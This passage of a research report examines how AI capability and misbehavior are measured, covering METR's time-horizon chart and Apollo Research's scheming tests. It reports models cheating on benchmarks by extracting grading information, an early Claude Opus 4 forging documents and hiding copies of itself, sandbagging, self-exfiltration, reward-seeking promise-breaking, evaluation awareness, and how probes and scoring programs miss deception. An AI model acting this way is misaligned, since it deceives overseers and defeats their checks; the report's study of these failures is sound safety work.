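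Some of the speed-up may also come from measuring ability by how long tasks take humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (October 2026) re-estimated the horizons without assuming that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimated horizons of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Models were moving through the easier range during the period that gives the fastest doubling time, so a fit that starts in 2024 may overstate how quickly horizons grow above 30 minutes.

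Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to all such charts. He argues that calling AI improvement exponential requires a scale on which each step always means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. Fithian's result is a concrete case of this problem. The horizons are still meaningful, because a doubling is still a doubling in human working time, but a straight line on METR's chart does not show that AI ability in general is growing at a steady rate.

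The choice of tasks also affects the results. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with METR's first suite and 131 days with the second. The new tasks lowered METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

These problems affect short forecasts much less than long ones. Over six months, the horizon grows about 4-fold if it doubles every 89 days and about 2-fold if it doubles every 196 days. Over two years, it grows about 295-fold and 13-fold. METR looked only six months ahead when it used the trend to limit its estimate of the risk from models after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so it could assume the fastest plausible rate and still get a usable answer.

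### When the suite ran out of hard tasks

A test can locate a model's limit only if the model fails some of its tasks. METR's second suite had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. METR therefore measured human performance least on the long tasks, which matter most for testing the latest models.

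In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The doubling times in the table predict horizons of 7 to 9.5 hours for that month, all within the interval, so the estimate could not show which doubling time was right.

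METR also found a mistake in its own regularization, a setting that limits how closely a fitted curve follows the data. Correcting it on 3 March 2026 lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The doubling times in the table predate the correction. A starting point 20% lower would delay the 40-hour forecasts by one to two months, which is small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of years.

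In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The fastest forecast in the table was for a 40-hour horizon in August, which METR's suite could not have confirmed or ruled out by then.

One METR staff member had anticipated this in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Of 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. The staff member doubted that METR's capability team could create enough similar tasks to keep up for the rest of the year, and guessed that horizons on such tasks would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure them. The 89-day rate gives about 120 hours for that date. This forecast is based on measured models, but it predicts a quantity that METR may be unable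 to measure.

### A score that depends on the model's conduct

In June 2026 METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated often. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better score. In one case the model made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it.

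The model's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored these attempts. That range spans 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. The lowest estimate matches the slowest forecast for that month in the table, and the middle estimate, 71 hours, is more than double the fastest forecast.

None of METR's three scoring rules gives a clean measure of ability:

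- Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks that it could have solved honestly but chose to cheat on, so the result may be too low.
- Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. That is doubtful if it cheated because they were hard.
- Counting cheating as success includes a real ability, since an agent that can extract hidden source code might do the same outside a test. But the human times on METR's scale are for doing the task, and nobody timed people on stealing the answer.

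To interpret GPT-5.6 Sol's score, METR would need to know why the model cheated, which is a question about the model's inclinations. METR also believes that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different time horizon with different instructions. Earlier models cheated too rarely to change their estimates much, so METR could treat capability and conduct as separate subjects, but it could not do so with GPT-5.6 Sol.

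### Benchmark hours and working hours

Even an accurate time horizon doesn't establish how much useful work a model can do. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have results that a program can check, unlike the work in most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as limited resources and changing surroundings, and found that models did worse on the messier ones. Performance improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, though, which suggests that messiness lowers performance more than it slows improvement.

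The level also depends on whom METR timed. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models' results fitted the contractors' times. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and warns that someone who already knows the project would need less time.

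In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR acknowledges, and that the sample of people was small and biased. The original study used more than 800 human attempts, but most of the people came from leading universities, and very few of them attempted the longest tasks. A different sample might well move every horizon up or down. If it moved them all by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, and even a tenfold error would delay a forecast by less than two years at the original rate. His objection to the sample is therefore stronger against claims about what a model can do now than against the claim that horizons are growing fast.

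Two AI companies have since published data on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

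In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to dispute METR's chart. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes and Google's complete tasks of about nine minutes. Forecasts that extend METR's results using a general index of AI capability give task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts predict.

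The largest gaps Naam reports are between real work and extrapolations, because METR had not measured those models. The highest 80% horizon he shows on METR's chart is four hours, for Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, a ratio within the range Kwa and colleagues found between contractors and maintainers. This comparison favors METR, because OpenAI's figures cover later months than the Mythos result.

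Whether agents are improving more slowly at real work depends on the success rate one chooses. Fitting METR's formula roughly to OpenAI's published percentages, using the middle of each range of task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is a doubling every five months or so. The 80% horizon is about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. This calculation is very rough because it uses only two points for each month, but it suggests that OpenAI's agents became much more likely to finish long tasks and hardly more dependable on short ones. Naam is right about dependable work, while METR's chart is more accurate about the growth in what agents sometimes manage.

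That distinction also supports an objection to the Mythos result that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He wrote that 50% is a low bar and gives little information about reliability, which he considers the main problem with this kind of AI. METR replies to such complaints that its 50% and 80% trends are very similar and that it expects the same at higher rates. It cannot confirm this for 99% because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

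### Measuring the effect on people's work

METR's 2025 randomized trial measured usefulness directly and found that AI tools slowed developers by 19%. The best models at the time had horizons of one to two hours on METR's suite, so a horizon of that length does not necessarily translate into saved time.

The follow-up trial lost much of its value because AI had improved, and developers held back work they expected it to speed up. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. AI then saves a quarter of the total time. If the developer withholds the five tasks that AI helps with, the trial will show no saving. METR concluded that its raw data probably understated the true speed-up.

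Developers had also begun running several agents at once. If a job takes a developer two hours alone and an agent three, a developer running three agents at once finishes three jobs in three hours instead of six. Output has doubled, but a trial that records time per task would show a 50% slowdown.

Both faults push the estimate in the same direction, so the follow-up still provides evidence that newer tools save time. METR has tried other methods to find out how much. One was an analysis of 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with a coding agent, meant to give an upper limit on the time saved. Several more appear in METR's *Notes*, a collection of its less polished research. In July 2026, for example, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. He based this on Anthropic's report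 that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. His estimate calls for caution because it depends on how well lines of code represent progress. METR reported in another note that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests of a popular coding benchmark.

### Forecasts of particular skills

Apollo Research and the UK institute have both made narrower forecasts than METR's. Kwa and colleagues group Apollo Research's 2025 forecasting paper with other attempts to predict scores on particular benchmarks. Such predictions are easy to check afterwards because they concern a named test. But they soon stop being useful, because no model can score above 100% and a perfect score doesn't measure how much further the model's abilities extend. METR designed its time scale to avoid that ceiling, but this works only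 as long as METR has harder tasks to add.

The UK institute's May 2026 forecast concerned cyber tasks, and the length of those that AI could complete was also doubling every few months. This is more relevant to anyone worried about AI-assisted hacking than a trend measured on a mixture of software jobs. It is also some check on METR's choice of tasks, because a different organization found rapid exponential growth. It is a weaker check on whether the growth extends to other kinds of work, because success at hacking, like success at those software jobs, is easy to verify. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered other areas, such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found exponential growth there too, although the time horizons themselves differed widely and the data for many of these areas were less robust.

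METR's longest-range forecast relies much more on theory. In February 2026 Kwa described an eight-parameter model that predicts AI will have automated 99% of AI research and development by around 2032. Measurements set some of the model's inputs, but its result also depends on how it connects better AI to faster research, which tests of today's agents can't settle.

### Work that a program cannot grade

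In 2026 METR began looking for measures that would stay useful for longer. In July it proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an improvement costs the same whether people or AI agents make it. Smaller improvements are usually cheaper with AI, and larger ones with people.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the results. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models started from a well-optimized version and could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The measure counts partial progress and has no fixed ceiling. However, it covers only one project so far, and METR considers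 the estimate of human costs very uncertain.

METR (2026) used only five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September, including a low-budget version of the speedrun and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and a longer list of small programming jobs would have provided little evidence about that.

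METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

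Models improved on these tasks too. METR described newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such grades are hard to turn into a growth rate because nobody knows how far apart they are. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish. METR is now measuring something closer to the research it worries about, but the grades now come from its own employees' opinions instead of a program that returned a pass or a fail.

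### What people do with the chart

Critics also say the chart intensifies the race it describes. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI companies have "fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores" and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centers in the hope of keeping the line going up. It repeats a remark, which it calls only a slight exaggeration, that the chart is holding up the world's stock markets.

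The chart has plausibly encouraged some of this. Investors can understand "12 hours" far more easily than a score on an obscure test. But companies had other reasons to spend, such as rising sales, and the article gives no way to separate the effect of those reasons from the chart's. Competition over scores could also make the chart less accurate. If developers trained their models on tasks like METR's, horizons would rise faster than the models' usefulness in other work.

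METR has tried to correct the most common misreadings of time horizons. A time horizon does not measure how long an agent can work by itself, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any job for a day. A model that solves 1,000 one-hour problems does not have a 1,000-hour horizon, because many people could work on those problems in parallel. In January 2026 Kwa published a separate note on the method's limitations. These explanations are accurate and easy to find, but people share the graph without them. METR released the Mythos result with its warning about the 16-hour limit, but panic still followed, and Marcus wrote his article in response.

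METR's findings on acceleration have a similar effect. Its November assessment of Anthropic estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz drew from this the "naive extrapolation" that AI might be less than a year from fully improving itself, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The report measured a change over roughly one year at one company, which doesn't show whether the change will reinforce itself.

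AI companies make the clearest policy use of these measurements. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the November report, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. This was her own judgment, and METR had said in the September evaluation that it was not checking whether Anthropic complied with any particular threshold. There is less evidence that governments act on METR's forecasts. OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development, which would make measurements of this kind a legal requirement. Such a rule could require companies to report their agents' success rates each month, as OpenAI has begun to do, without requiring agreement on where the trend will lead.

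## Can a model's inclination to misbehave be measured?

Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed once. An inclination is harder to measure because testers have to estimate how often the model would misbehave when it could also behave well, in situations they can usually only simulate. Much of the public evidence comes from Apollo Research, which has since revised several of its early conclusions.

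### How a scheming test works

In one of Apollo's tests, an AI agent learns that a company is about to install a different model on a server the agent can reach. The agent can carry on with its assigned work, or it can secretly copy its own files to the server. Apollo calls this test self-exfiltration, and its other scheming tests have a similar structure:

1. The instructions give the agent a goal, such as spreading renewable energy.
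2. The agent comes across information showing that its developers or users want something that conflicts with the goal.
3. The agent has an opening to act covertly, for instance by copying files or switching off a monitoring program.
4. Testers repeat the scenario many times and count the runs in which the agent takes the opening.

Testers need to run each scenario many times because the same model may scheme in one run and comply in the next. Even if a model behaves well in all 100 runs of a scenario, its true rate of scheming there could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A developer whose agents do millions of jobs would want a much lower limit, across far more scenarios than anyone has built.

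Apollo Research first published results from these tests in December 2024, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*. "In-context" means the model gets its goal and discovers the conflict during the task itself. Apollo tested six models and found that several, including OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. According to Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), the models disabled oversight, tried to copy their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), deliberately did badly on ability tests, and kept up a deception through several rounds of questions. The study showed that models of that time could behave this way, but it did not estimate how often they would do so in ordinary use.

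### The advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo had to turn such results into advice in the spring of 2025, when Anthropic let it test an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo used two main wordings. In the strong nudge, it told the model to achieve its goal in the long term and that nothing else mattered, while in the milder wording it only stated the goal.

In the most extreme run, the early version tried to protect a fictional farming company's animal-welfare policy. It forged a legal commitment with signatures from regulators and shareholders, drafted a press release, hid backup copies of itself, and wrote a script meant to restore its preferred settings after it was removed. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, published that June, notes that the plan would probably have failed even in a toy setting, partly because the model had scheduled the script incorrectly.

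Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy this version, even inside the company. Under the strong nudge, the model schemed much more than any model Apollo had tested before, and with the milder wording it schemed at least occasionally on almost every test. Apollo did not, however, think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

Apollo later compared the early version with the one Anthropic released. Without the strong nudge, the released version schemed about half as often. With the nudge, the two versions did not differ significantly overall, and the released version did better on four tasks and worse on three. A developer who looked only at the results with the nudge would have concluded that the model had not improved.

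By June, Apollo was unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic had trained the model or what protections would surround it, and it found it hard to infer real conduct from its tests. It suggested a more precise recommendation, that Anthropic find out where the scheming came from and do more safety training before deploying the model. This gives a developer something definite to do. However, in the new wording Apollo also predicted that everyday users would probably experience some deception, though it had just said that such inferences from staged tests to real use were difficult.

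### Ability and inclination in one score

Apollo Research originally meant the strong nudge, an instruction to pursue a goal no matter what, to isolate ability. If the instruction overrode the model's own inclinations, the test would measure only whether the model could work out that scheming was useful. But Apollo concluded that the scores mix ability and inclination, because a model that sees the advantage of scheming may still decline to do it.

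Two models can scheme equally often but differ in their inclination to scheme. Suppose each schemes in 30% of runs. The first recognizes every opportunity and takes 30% of them, while the second recognizes only 30% but takes every one it recognizes. The first is fairly restrained. The second is limited only by its ability to recognize opportunities, so it would become much more dangerous if it grew more perceptive.

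The milder wording has a similar problem, because the model is still pursuing a goal that the testers supplied. Apollo considered only one version of its tests a clean measure of inclination. In that version, the instructions give the model no goal, and it answers questions after learning that a high score will lead developers to remove some of its abilities. If it deliberately scores low, which is called sandbagging, it must have acquired the tendency in training.

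*SchemeArena* (2026) tries to separate inclination from ability by systematically varying agents' instructions. It measures inclination by whether agents scheme voluntarily, and ability by whether they succeed when given guidance. The comparison is useful, but an agent given guidance may also fail because it is unwilling to follow it.

Apollo ran into related trouble when it tried to test the component abilities of scheming separately. In May 2024 it built "precursor" tests of whether agents could reason about themselves and keep track of what other people knew. In one, an agent had to send an email containing a word that a filter was secretly scrambling, so it had to notice the filter and change it. If models needed such abilities to scheme, low scores would show that they were not yet dangerous, and rising scores would give early warning.

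In July 2025, Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* checked this idea on 22 models, running each test 100 times per model. Apollo looked for a precursor score below which models reliably had low scheming scores. Many of the thresholds it tried missed models that went on to scheme. The easy versions of the precursor tests were somewhat useful, but the hard versions either did not predict scheming or predicted it in the wrong direction. On the filter task, for example, even very capable models scored zero without a hint because they rarely suspected that something was altering their words.

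Bad design may be only part of the reason the precursor tests predicted scheming scores poorly. Apollo also compared both sets of scores with a general index of model ability. The correlation was 0.82 for the precursor tests and a statistically insignificant 0.41 for the scheming tests. If scheming scores depend partly on a model's inclination to scheme, no test of ability could predict them well. Either way, the result is a problem for safety policies that require closer scrutiny only after a model triggers an early-warning test. Apollo recommended testing the dangerous capability directly wherever possible.

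### What the scoring program counts

A scheming rate also depends on how testers define and detect the behavior. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent project that got two badly misleading results from a rebuilt version of Apollo's test software.

The first was a false alarm, in which OpenAI's o1 appeared to scheme much more when it believed nobody was evaluating it. The testers had put an empty file in place, and the scoring program recorded it as a violation before the model had done anything. Of 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives, and the apparent effect disappeared once the team corrected the program.

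The second error was in the opposite direction. Agents learned that a company was about to deploy a harmful AI system alongside them, and the program counted secret attempts to sabotage it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12%, which made it look almost indifferent to the harm. When the team classified the full transcripts, it found that the model had responded in all 60 runs. In 88% of them it had objected openly, for example by recommending in its report that the company not deploy the system.

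The 12% was an accurate count of covert actions, but it does not show whether an agent reported a problem to its overseers or ignored it. The team's own classifier also warrants some caution, since one person labeled the 35 transcripts used for its final check. People found both errors only by reading the transcripts, which few readers of a published scheming rate will do.

### When the model recognizes the test

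Even a perfectly scored test can mislead if the model knows it is being tested. Apollo saw early signs of this in the self-exfiltration scenario, when agents noticed that the file supposedly containing the new model was far too small and concluded that it could not be real. Other agents noticed implausible dates. Apollo fixed these details, but testers can only fix the clues they have found.

In June 2025, Apollo Research found that models wrote about being tested, and acted on that belief, in fewer than 1% of runs. Apollo checked only superficially and could not read the reasoning of OpenAI's models. Less than a year later, it observed its highest rate of evaluation awareness yet in Meta's Muse Spark.

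Counting such remarks underestimates awareness, because a model can recognize a test without writing about it. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned its awareness in only 0.8%. How often models mention being evaluated also depends on the test. In the project that rebuilt Apollo's software, they did so in 60% to 87% of runs when a memo told them that someone was logging and reviewing their actions. With an ordinary note about quality checks, the rate was between 0% and 40%, although the team ran only ten trials per model.

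Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being evaluated changes a model's behavior. In Apollo's joint study with OpenAI, o3 misbehaved more when researchers removed its reasoning about being evaluated. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness in two Claude models, and certain kinds of misbehavior increased somewhat. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, by contrast, reports that models acted about the same whether a memo told them they were being evaluated or in real use. Awareness may not have influenced the models, or they may have treated the memo about real use as false.

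If testers cannot tell whether a model noticed a test, or whether noticing would change its behavior, they cannot say how closely its behavior in the test matches its behavior in real use. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo's short summary gives no reason, but *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a commentary on LessWrong, attributes the decision to evaluation awareness so high that Apollo could not get meaningful results.

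One response is to make tests more like real work. Apollo Research reported in *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) that records of agents in actual use help it design better scenarios. Apollo was also working on planting false beliefs in models and altering their internal activity. It expected these methods to keep tests informative for longer, but not indefinitely.

### Reading internal activity

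As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to recognize a pattern in them. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, for example that the model is being deceptive. Testers hope that probes can detect deception even in a model that has learned to write innocent-looking text.

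In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo trained several kinds of probe on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on situations unlike the training examples. In one, the model concealed insider trading, as in Apollo's earlier stock-trader scenario. In another, it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple probe based on logistic regression was best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated conversations.

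Later work shows how far a good average result can be from a usable alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents. If someone picked one run with falsification and one without, the probe would give the first a higher score about 98% of the time. But real monitoring needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and false alarms are expensive:

| Share of harmless turns that set off the alarm | Share of falsifying runs that the probe detected |
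|---|---|
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 1% | 18.9% |

At the stricter setting, the probe would raise about 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 harmless turns and still miss four out of five runs in which the agent had falsified something.

The agents in that experiment were Google's Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a transcript of their work. The result therefore shows that falsification can be detected from a transcript using another model's activations, but it is not evidence about what was happening inside Gemini. To learn that, an evaluator would need Gemini's own activations, and developers control access to their models' activations.

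Probes may also detect something other than deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes evidence that probes like Apollo's often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive, perhaps because they respond to imaginative writing in general. *Telling FIBS* (2026) suggests that models represent different forms of deception differently, so a probe trained on one form may miss another. It also reports mixed results from comparisons between probes and monitors that read only text.

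More varied training examples should help detect ordinary lies. Competent scheming is harder to detect because researchers have no confirmed examples to train on. They have to use deception that they instructed, staged or happened to catch, and hope that competent scheming looks similar inside the model.

### Changing what the model expects to be rewarded

Another approach is to change a model's beliefs and see whether its behavior changes. Apollo used this approach with OpenAI to study reward-seeking, in which a model aims for high marks from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. A reward-seeking model and a model that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, researchers have to create a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers intend.

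Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this in three steps:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. In one version, the grader favored double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership favored single ones.
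2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each followed the grader.

If R is the rate at which a copy shows a feature f, such as double quotation marks, then:

gap = R(grader prefers f, leadership opposes it) − R(grader opposes f, leadership prefers it)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues converted the rates to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. This let them compare features that are normally rare with ones that are normally common.

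The documents give the two authorities conflicting preferences because, in early experiments that described only one authority's preference, models tended to assume that the others wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader might therefore have been trying to please its users.

Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs in because, when the instructions stated the preferences, some models recognized that they were being tested. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style.

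The main experiment used four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during capabilities training that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often on coding style. Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty with an early and a late version. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

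| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and raised them almost 70-fold in the late one. The late version's 87% rate of broken promises was close to its rate before anyone altered its beliefs. It kept its promises mainly when it believed the grader wanted honesty.

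The method also passed a check on models that Højmark and colleagues had not trained. Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by altering the tests that graded them. On one coding feature, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in that of Kimi K2.5. This matched Redwood's impression that the cheating was more deeply ingrained in gpt-oss-120b.

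This is better evidence about motive than a scheming rate, because the researchers changed one belief and saw the behavior change with it. But the evidence comes from one training run, short programming tasks, and versions of o3 that OpenAI had not given safety training. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so if a new model showed no gap, testers might not know whether the model was free of reward-seeking or the documents had failed to change its beliefs. Future models might also detect that someone had altered their beliefs.

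The method cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that is scheming, and seeks approval to protect a hidden aim. But a strong reward-seeker would probably do well on tests of its inclinations if it guessed that testers wanted good behavior, so a high degree of reward-seeking is a reason to give less weight to a reassuring result from any other test.

### Reviewing the training run

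Højmark and colleagues could see the trend only because OpenAI gave them access to several versions of o3 from the same training run. Apollo Research wants outsiders to have such access routinely. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses well when to scheme and nobody can follow its reasoning. A finished model might meet both conditions even if an earlier version did not, so the evidence of scheming might exist only partway through training.

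Apollo proposed three kinds of review. Evaluators could test intermediate versions of the model, inspect the training data and rewards to see whether the model had gained from deceptive behavior, and examine the developer's record of what went wrong during training and how the developer responded.

That record matters because fixes that are each reasonable can add up to something harmful. For example, a developer might notice alarming thoughts in a model's written reasoning and train it on examples with nicer-looking reasoning. After enough rounds, the model may have learned to keep alarming thoughts out of the text. Evaluators testing the finished model would see clean reasoning, and they could learn only from the record how training had produced it.

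When Apollo proposed these assessments in July 2026, it intended to carry them out but had not announced one. It was very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and nobody knows how much repair is too much. Nobody has observed a coherent schemer emerging from ordinary training either, so nobody can confirm that a review would find one. Developers would also have to share some of their most valuable secrets before evaluators could develop the method properly.

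### METR's record of real incidents

In its Frontier Risk Report, METR gave more weight to incidents in which agents had knowingly acted against their users' intentions than to staged tests. It plotted each incident on two axes, overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far the agent went beyond what the user wanted, for example by breaking out of a restricted environment. Deceptiveness covers what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence.

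METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases. METR assigned each case one of four levels for overreach and one of four for deception, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the cases within each level. Twenty-five cases combined overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

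These cases are better evidence that agents misbehave on real tasks than a staged scenario would be, because nobody designed the situations to provoke misbehavior. Evaluation awareness may still have affected some of the cases in the chart, however, because 18 of them come from METR's own capability tests.

The larger weakness is that METR cannot calculate a rate from the incidents. It chose the 18 cases from its own tests out of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, because they were interesting. For incidents elsewhere, nobody outside the companies knows how many jobs the agents did without trouble. Another 21 cases come from documents that Anthropic published about its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. That difference may reflect how much each company discloses more than how its models behave. METR also cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept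 to themselves.

A staged test can present a rare temptation that no agent has yet encountered in real use, but the agent may recognize the test. Incident records cover real temptations, but only those that an agent acted on and someone noticed. Both methods would miss a model that was waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

### What a developer can decide from the results

Anthropic has already used propensity evidence in a safety argument. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 cites an alignment assessment that found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The report also argues that the model could not have undermined the assessment, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. Confidence in the finding about the model's inclinations therefore depends partly on its limited abilities, and this support will weaken as models become more reliable.

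Anthropic searched for signs that Opus 4.6 was deliberately underperforming and found none, but *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes the company acknowledging that subtle, unspoken sandbagging "could easily go undetected".

Redwood Research argued in 2026 that current alignment assessments do not strongly support their conclusions. This criticism is strongest when the conclusion is reassuring. A model that behaves well in a test may be well-behaved, may have recognized the test, or may have misbehaved in a way the scoring program did not count. When a model forges documents to protect its goal, as an early version of Opus 4 did, there are fewer innocent explanations, although testers still have to rule out a scoring error and consider how strongly they pressured the model.

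Apollo often makes a more modest claim, that a new model looks no worse than earlier ones. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. Giving every model the same test keeps some of the test's flaws from distorting the comparison. Evaluation awareness can still distort it if the newer model is better at recognizing tests. A series of such comparisons could also miss a gradual rise in risk, since each new model only has to resemble its recent predecessors.

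Propensity results can justify adding protections but can't yet justify removing them. If a coding agent copies access keys in five of 100 ordinary jobs, the company using it has good reason to block its access to the keys, whatever caused the copying. If the agent copies none, the company still needs monitoring and access limits, because 100 jobs could miss a behavior that is rare or that disappears when the agent detects a test.

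## What happens when an evaluator helps to fix what it found?

The clearest public example of an evaluator judging a remedy it helped to make is a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Apollo helped OpenAI train two models to scheme less, then led the tests of whether the training had worked. The tests showed a steep fall in bad behavior, but when the two organizations announced the result, they also explained why it might overstate the improvement.

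### Training two models not to scheme

The study measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. For example, a coding agent would be acting covertly if it copied access keys and left this out of its report to the user. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the researchers used such actions as a stand-in for scheming and found them in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

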